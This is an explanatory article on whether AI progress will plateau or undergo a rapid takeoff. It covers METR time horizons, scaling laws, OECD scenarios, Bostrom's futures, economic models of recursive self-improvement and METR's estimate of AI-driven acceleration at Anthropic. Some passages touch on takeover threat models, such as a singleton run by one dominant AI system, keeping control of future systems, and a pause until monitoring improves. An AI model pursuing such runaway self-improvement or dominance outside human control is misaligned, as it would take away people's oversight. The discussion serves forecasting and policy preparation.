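# Preparing for an AI capability plateau or a rapid takeoff under deep uncertainty

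## What do plateau, takeoff and deep uncertainty mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could stop improving near its present level, which is usually called a capability plateau. It could also keep improving at roughly its recent pace, or improve much faster as AI systems take over the research that produces better AI, which is usually called a takeoff. A government that expects a plateau can concentrate on the spread and regulation of systems it can already inspect, while one that expects a takeoff has to think about systems nobody has seen yet and how people would keep control of them. Governments have to prepare before they know which will happen, because new laws and testing bodies take years to set up and a takeoff might be over in months.

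The computer scientists and roboticists interviewed for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had low confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress even to the end of the decade (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026). Planners therefore commit money and people before they know which path AI progress will take. They also share a vocabulary drawn from computer science, philosophy and policy analysis, in which "plateau" has two meanings whose timescales differ by thousands of years.

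### Capability plateau

A capability plateau is a lasting halt, or near-halt, in the progress of the most advanced AI systems. Use of existing systems may still spread for many years. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, which gained speed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the sound barrier. People still fly far more now than they did in 1960.

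Several other situations resemble a plateau. In a slowdown, the best systems still improve, but in smaller steps. Antibiotic research slowed in this way after the 1960s, when chemists had made the easier discoveries. A temporary pause can't be distinguished from a plateau until it ends, and AI research has recovered from such "winters" before. In a halt imposed by policy, the next capabilities remain within reach, but somebody has decided against building them, and the halt lasts only as long as that decision. A lasting halt can amount to a plateau, and Hobbs and colleagues list policy as a possible cause of one, along with technical limits and a fall in investment. Slow adoption concerns only the use of AI. Offices and hospitals may change little during years when the best systems improve quickly, so flat productivity figures are poor evidence that AI has stalled.

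There is also no agreed scale for measuring a plateau. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a claim such as "hitting the wall" needs a measure on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Benchmark scores can usually rank two models, but they cannot show how much better the higher one is. Scores also level off once models answer nearly every question correctly, even if the models keep improving.

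### Time horizon

The most widely used attempt at a scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. They put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

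To obtain the figure, METR pays professionals to attempt each task and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success p on a task of human length t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The numbers a and b come from the model's record of successes and failures. At p = ½ the exponent is zero, so log t equals a/b, and that value of t is the 50% time horizon.

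METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, based on how long they take people, not how long GPT-5 can work without help. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The figure also does not cover all two-hour tasks, because METR draws mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, uses problems that a program can mark, and compares the model with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor.

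The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress in ability may therefore speed up or slow down while the horizon's doubling time stays steady.

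### Takeoff, recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before, to well beyond human level. It is rapid if it takes months or a few years. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at doing that research. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by this loop, in which each gain makes the next come sooner.

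The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) quotes. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

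Bostrom points out that self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion, because researchers make the easiest improvements first and each later one takes more work. An explosion follows only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next step, and if that growth lasts long enough to matter. For example, if each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and each improvement needs one and a half times as much work as the last, then each improvement takes three quarters as long as the last and progress speeds up. If each improvement instead needs three times as much work, it takes 50% longer than the last and progress slows down. AI is improving itself in both cases, so evidence that AI systems help to build their successors does not by itself show that an explosion has begun.

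How fast a takeoff happens is also a separate question from when it starts. People who expect a sudden transition usually expect it soon, but as Bostrom observes, neither belief implies the other. A rapid takeoff could begin after decades of plateau.

### Four scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues offer governments four classes of scenario for AI in 2030, based on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends. They find the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four. The OECD says the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

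| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Software task completed half the time | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Short, clearly scoped tasks, with detailed prompting and review by people; false statements still hurt reliability | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Well-scoped tasks of hours or days; useful assistants, though people check important decisions | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
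| Progress continues | Many professional tasks of about a month, if wholly digital; people set goals and limits; learning on the job is still imperfect | 24 days | Chips doubling in power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Most or all cognitive tasks as well as people or better; systems pursue and revise broad goals; robots mostly still lag | More than a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

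The task lengths follow simple rules. In "stalls", the horizon stops growing at double its 2025 value. In "slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In "continues", the doubling time stays constant, and in "accelerates", each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling in "accelerates" takes seven months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months, or just under six years. No real process will do this, but the arithmetic shows that a small change in assumption can turn steady growth into explosive growth.

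The four classes do not cover every possibility. AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. It might also stall unevenly, as in one variant of "stalls" where systems improve at coding and mathematics but the gains do not carry over to other work. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities. The experts they consulted tended to expect outcomes in the range of "slows" and "continues", but all of them considered a wide range plausible.

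The paper's evidence stops at October 2025, and AI has since passed parts of its "stalls" description. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is rough, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (5.3 to 66 hours) exceeds four hours. By November 2026, METR had moved to a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research have also become harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) gives the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as about a work week, or 40 hours. The "slows" scenario allows for a horizon of two days in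 mid-2030. Forty hours is close to that if a day means 24 hours, and well beyond it if a day means a working day.

Other parts of the "stalls" description remain more accurate. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a plateau began today, AI would therefore be much stronger than the OECD's stalled AI at work a computer can check, but still unreliable where success depends on judgment.

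### Bostrom's four families of futures

Bostrom works on a far longer timescale and treats a hundred thousand years as a reasonable span to consider. He sorts humanity's possible futures into four types. In extinction, the species dies out and nothing continues it. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers without escaping the cycle. In a plateau, technology levels off and the human condition stays roughly as it is now. In posthumanity, technological or economic development radically changes that condition, whether or not anyone alters human biology.

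Bostrom considers a permanent plateau near the present level implausible. It would mean that humanity has reached its final state during what the historian Vaclav Smil regards as the fastest change in 5,000 years of recorded history. It would also break long economic trends. If growth continued at the pace of the preceding half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. Finally, a plateau would require that foreseeable technologies, such as control over ageing, never arrive. Bostrom asks people who doubt these technologies whether they think they will only take longer or will never arrive, even in 200 or 10,000 years.

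A plateau somewhat above the present level avoids the odd timing but still needs a cause. Bostrom finds no law of nature that would cause one. Technical difficulty would have to block every route to a posthuman condition, whether through biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI. A decision to give up further development would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years, and the means of enforcing it, such as total surveillance, might themselves transform the human condition.

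The economic extrapolation is the weakest part of this case. Later in the same paper, Bostrom criticises the futurist Ray Kurzweil, noting that one may doubt whether exponential trends will last another four decades. The question "never, or only later?" is harder to answer, but it is persuasive only over very long spans of time, so it gives no reason to think a twenty-year stall in AI unlikely. AI could also stop improving for good while biology kept advancing, so an argument against a plateau for civilisation does not rule out a plateau in AI.

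Three large concerns depend on which path AI takes. Extinction is the death of the human species without any successor. It is one kind of existential catastrophe, a class that also includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A singleton is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a world government, a global dictatorship or one dominant AI system, so the term covers both good and bad outcomes. Transcendence, which Bostrom calls posthumanity, is a change so large that people or their successors no longer live within the present limits of the human condition. It may come gradually or abruptly. A rapid takeoff could bring all three within a few years, whereas a plateau would at least change the timing.

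### Deep uncertainty

Someone betting on the throw of a die knows nearly everything that matters to the bet except which face will come up. The die has six faces, each with a one in six chance, and the players agree on what a win is worth. If they suspect the die is loaded, they can throw it a few hundred times and count the results. This is a known risk, so a gambler can calculate a fair price for the bet.

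*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the right model of the forces that shape the future, the probabilities to put into the model, and the value of the possible outcomes.

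Planning for AI has all of these problems. In Hobbs and colleagues' survey of expert views, some experts think present systems work mainly by sophisticated memorisation and will reach a ceiling, while others point to signs of genuine abstraction in them, so they disagree about the model. Probabilities are so contested that the paper offers none. People may also disagree about values, with one seeing transcendence as the fulfilment of human potential and another as the end of everything worth keeping. Advanced AI will also arrive only once, so there are no repeated trials to learn from.

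Lempert and colleagues conclude that a policy tuned to a single best guess may fail if the future turns out differently. They prefer a robust policy, which does acceptably well in every plausible scenario but may not be the best in any of them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on predictions under such uncertainty can undermine trust as well as lead to bad decisions.

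Forecasts still have some use. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, argued that preparation requires healthy institutions and a capacity to learn, not accurate prediction. Bostrom replies that both rely on prediction to some degree. Lessons from the past help only if they will still apply, and a planner who wants resilient institutions has to judge which ones will be resilient, and against what.

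## What could make AI progress stall, and is it stalling?

AI was still improving quickly at the end of 2026, so a plateau would have to come from something that has not yet taken effect. Developers could run short of chips, electricity, money or training data. They could also get all of these and find that each increase adds less ability than the last. Or present methods might never produce certain abilities, such as learning on the job, however much developers spend.

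Developers train a model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. Post-training prepares it for use, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces behavior that scores well. One stage can stall while the other keeps improving, which appears to have happened at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. This explains much of the confusion over whether AI progress had stalled.

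### Diminishing returns

Researchers track pretraining by its loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes how loss falls along a predictable curve, a power law, as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power used in training ("compute"). A common form of the curve is:

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss and C is compute. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate A and α from experiments.

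Suppose α is 0.1 and the removable part of the loss, A / C^α, starts at 1. Reducing it to 0.9 takes 2.9 times as much compute. Reducing it from 0.9 to 0.8 means multiplying compute by a further 3.2, and going from 0.6 to 0.5 means multiplying it by 6.2. Halving the removable loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the original compute.

How long that takes depends on how fast the inputs grow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, combines three trends of the past decade. Each year, the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together these trends raise "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra compute, about tenfold a year.

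At that pace, the halving in the example takes three years. If spending stopped rising and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year and the halving would take 4.6 years. If only the fall in hardware prices continued, it would take 17 years. Slower growth in inputs therefore slows progress, and only an end to all growth stops it. With flat spending, the halving would probably take longer than 4.6 years, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

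There is also no reliable formula for converting loss into ability. Genewein and colleagues note that progress will be slow if steady gains in ability need exponentially growing effective compute, but that ability will grow exponentially if it is proportional to effective compute. Hobbs and colleagues point out that scaling laws are patterns in past data and do not guarantee that more scaling will bring useful gains.

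Measured AI ability has so far risen faster over time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that three of its four measures sped up around the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, which are trained with far more reinforcement learning (RL) and work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, improved at a steady rate. Epoch AI suggests that this test, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools, does not resemble the conditions that recent RL has trained for. If so, the speed-up is partly confined to the kinds of work developers have chosen to train models on.

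### Chips, power and money

A leading chip factory takes years to build, as do the power lines and generators for a training site that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A shortage of either would slow the annual growth of compute, but existing data centres would keep running. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. They think AI development might continue at its current pace without a major blocker until at least 2030.

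RL may reach a limit sooner. A developer that gives RL a small share of its chips can expand that share very quickly, but only until RL takes up most of its training compute. Hobbs and colleagues expected growth in compute for reasoning training to slow by 2026 for this reason. Some of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have been a one-time gain.

Spending is the input to AI progress whose growth most clearly has to slow. If hardware investment kept growing 2.5-fold a year, an annual budget of $10 billion would reach about $95 trillion after ten years, close to the current output of the whole world economy. Growth at this rate must end well before then, but we can't tell from this calculation in which year.

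The growth in AI spending could end early if investors lose confidence. AI companies build data centres before they have the revenue to pay for them, so a disappointing model or a few bad quarters could cut off funding even if the technology was still improving. The evidence from 2026 points to real demand. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that Anthropic and OpenAI had found products customers will pay for. He cited strong rumours that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter, and stories of companies surprised by the size of their AI bills. These are only rumours and anecdotes, and a profitable quarter would not by itself pay for hardware spending that more than doubles every year.

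### Training data

The data used to train leading models has grown 2.6-fold a year since 2010, according to Hobbs and colleagues. At that rate, a developer needs almost 120 times as much data every five years, and people do not write good text nearly that fast. Developers can respond by choosing data better or having models generate more.

Better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han paired each year's published recipe for building a model with each year's public dataset, trained small models on the combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

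If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues assume, perhaps because some techniques help only in much larger models. The experiment also suggests that a data shortage would slow progress more than the usual accounts imply. If most efficiency gains come from better data, running out of ways to improve the data would slow two of the inputs to progress.

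Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a data shortage fairly smoothly by training models on the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world. This is easiest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Fields such as management and philosophy have no such check, so a model that learns from its own output may learn its own mistakes.

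### Reliability, continual learning and physical work

Small error rates add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. Progress may therefore look stalled when a model is slightly below the reliability a job needs, and a small improvement may then look like a breakthrough.

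Software offers the most direct evidence of a stall in reliability. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. A post on the blog Entropic Thoughts points out that this stricter standard reduces the 50% time horizon in METR's study from 50 minutes to 8. METR fitted a gently rising line to the rate of acceptable changes, but the post argues that there has been no improvement since early 2025. The data predate most 2026 models, and Willison, who uses coding agents himself, noticed a marked improvement in November 2025. METR's finding is still a good reason to distrust progress measured only by automated tests.

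Continual learning means improving at a job by doing it. The parameters of a released model, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed. The model can keep notes and read them later, but it does not become more skilled over months of practice as a new employee would. Physical work is difficult because robots have no equivalent of the internet's huge stock of text to learn from, and each failed attempt takes time and may break something.

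Hobbs and colleagues list both among the areas where people still outperform AI. They also include a "forgetful AI" and a "digital-only AI" as variants of the scenario in which rapid progress continues to 2030. A lasting failure in either area could leave nursing and construction much as they are while AI kept transforming software and mathematics.

### The plateau talk of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and some commentators took the smaller improvement as a sign that AI had reached a plateau. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer record, so progress on this measure was speeding up.

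Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, doubling every 210 days would have brought the best model to about 3 hours and 15 minutes by late November 2025, and doubling every 135 days to about 4 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, was above both projections at 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with one of METR's researchers. An analysis of METR's later update, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

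The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow.

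Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also shows no stall, but no acceleration either. The best score rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August, and then to 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. That is about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5. The score rose by only 0.3 points between August and October 2025, which would have looked like a plateau at the time, but faster growth had resumed by November.

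People who thought pretraining had stalled were closer to the truth. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that data OpenAI published a year later show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Progress continued through post-training in the meantime. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but were 22 points apart in capability, and that much of the gain came from RL.

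### OpenAI's pretraining record

The data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. The post expresses loss as log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower values are better.

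According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the three models typically gave the correct next token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimates range from about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet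 och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). If loss had followed a power law while compute grew steadily, its decline would have slowed instead.

*gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of saved-up research and unused compute in quick succession. If this is right, it is strong evidence that pretraining is not stalling now, but weaker evidence that it will keep accelerating.

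The power law gives this account some support. For loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute has to grow each year by roughly the seventh power of its old yearly factor. If effective compute had been tripling each year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If failed scale-ups had held it to 1.5-fold, it would have to grow 17-fold, which a company catching up might manage for a year. Anthropic's record also fits. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

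The measurement also has problems. The sample of code is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so without a correction the early models would look too good and progress before 2026 too slow. Raschka would like the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. The test also covers only code, so if a company adds more code to its training data, its models may improve faster on this test than in general.

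Capability indices show no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll describes a note in which METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem. This skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss barely changes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that loss does not depend on RL at all. Loss can therefore show whether pretraining has stalled, but not whether AI progress as a whole has stalled.

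Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the pace since February 2026, or about three years at the earlier pace. OpenAI's next few models should show whether 2026 was a brief catch-up or the start of a faster trend.

### Which plateaus would last?

A new stall in pretraining would more likely slow AI progress than stop it. Ivanov (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, 2026) found that among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, capability at equal pretraining loss still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) find it plausible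 that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes beyond human-level AI: more scale, new methods, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Each route faces its own obstacles, and the researchers consider how much these would slow progress an open question. They expect growth to follow an S-curve eventually, rising steeply and then levelling off, but nobody knows where the levelling will begin. Present methods could reach their limits by 2030, or progress could continue well past human level.

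The paper considers a stall exactly at human level less likely than a stall below it or no stall at all. The best reason to expect a stall at that level is that models learn from what people have written. Reinforcement learning weakens that reason because it rewards whatever works, including methods no person has tried. Limits on chips and electricity aren't tied to human ability either. A company whose AI matched a good researcher could run thousands of copies, and each copy would become cheaper to run every year.

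| Cause of a plateau | Still possible? | How long it would probably last |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chips or too little power | Yes, mainly as a slowdown | Several years, until new factories and power plants open |
| Less capital or investor confidence | Yes, and spending growth has to slow eventually | Years, until revenue or confidence recovers |
| Too little training data | Yes, mainly where computers cannot check the results | Until developers find new data or need less of it |
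| Diminishing returns in pretraining | Less likely soon, after the gains of 2026 | Possibly for good in pretraining, but other methods can continue |
| Abilities that present methods cannot produce | Yes, especially continual learning and physical work | Until someone finds a new method, which could take months or decades |

Only a missing method could plausibly hold AI back for decades, because more spending doesn't guarantee that researchers will find one by a given date. AI systems now help look for such methods, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much they speed up the work. Even during a long plateau, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task will fall at least fourfold a year, so a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would take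 about $1,000 or less in ten years.

A temporary plateau could also end abruptly. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they can monitor AI well enough. Larsen and colleagues argue that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms during the pause, and a company that later dropped the limit could use them all at once. A shortage of chips or money could have the same effect if research continued on a smaller scale. According to gw, OpenAI's pretraining showed a similar pattern in 2026, with the fastest improvement on record coming after two years of almost no progress.

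## What could make AI progress run away, and has it begun?

By late 2026 AI was very probably speeding up AI research at one leading company. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the difference. That is recursive self-improvement, but not yet an intelligence explosion, because a company can double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. Whether the pace keeps rising depends mostly on how quickly research gets harder and how far AI researchers can get without more chips.

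### How the loop works

A company starts the loop by having its AI systems do some of its research, such as writing code, running experiments and comparing results. With that help, its researchers find better algorithms and training data sooner. The company uses these to train a model that can do more kinds of research and costs less to run. It then gives the new model a larger share of the work. Since the same chips can now run more copies, research speeds up again.

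Better chips could drive a similar loop, but each round would take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use a better model almost as soon as it has trained it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrate on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

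AI already does much of the routine work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI carried out on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Neither measure shows how much faster the research went. The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

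### When does the loop sustain itself?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a simple economic model to weigh the growth of the AI workforce against the rising difficulty of new improvements. The result depends on one number, r, which economists call the returns to research effort. It measures how many times software efficiency, the amount of research work a given chip can do, doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

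Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too. By the definition of r, the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. The workforce gets through research twice as fast, so the time for the next doubling, compared with the last, is:

T(next) / T(last) = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

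| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.5 | 15 |
| Third | 7.6 | 19 |
| Fourth | 6.0 | 24 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 30 |
| All five | 40 | 100 |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes only 79% as long. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 58 months if nothing else slowed progress. With r at 0.75, each doubling takes 2.52 times as much research as the last and 26% more time. AI still becomes 32 times as efficient in a little over eight years, which is very far from a plateau even though the loop is too weak for progress to run away.

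Most published estimates of r are above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

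All these values come from a period when companies were also buying many more chips every year. If the chips produced some of the gains, the return to research labour alone is lower. The values also come from past doublings, and r could fall as researchers run out of good ideas.

Each trip round the loop also takes time. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the pace cannot rise without limit unless this "generation time" shrinks rapidly towards zero. The acceleration would probably end once the generation time could not be shortened further. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. In the example with r at 1.5, the doubling time falls to three months after a little over three and a half years. If every doubling needed a new training run of that length, the pace would level off at 16-fold a year. Companies could avoid part of the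 delay by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, though nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

### Experiments need chips too

An AI researcher with a promising idea still has to test it, usually by training models. A common way to represent this is a Cobb–Douglas function, here with equal weight on labour and on computing power for experiments:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

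If experiment compute stays fixed, doubling the workforce produces only 1.41 times as much research. With r at 1.5, each doubling of efficiency still requires 1.59 times as much research as the last, so it takes 12% longer than the one before instead of 21% less time. In this version of the model, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2, and none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high.

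The equal weights are an assumption. If labour and experiments could not replace each other at all, like drivers and lorries, extra AI researchers would be useless once experiments took up every available chip. If they could replace each other easily, AI researchers might make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them more carefully. Tadepalli reports that existing estimates of how easily one can replace the other cover this whole range.

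More efficient software might also let researchers run experiments with less computing power. Whether that helps depends on how large the experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments can mislead, because some techniques work only in large models. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do so. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to get better evidence, since experts disagree widely about whether something will block the loop.

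### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly.

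METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An estimate of 1.4 would mean about five months of extra progress in the year, compared with about eleven months for 1.9.

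The figure also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at its old pace.

After considering all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the extra pace, AI alone made progress about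 1.7 times as fast as before, or about 1.3 times as fast using the lower estimate of 1.4 for the total speed-up.

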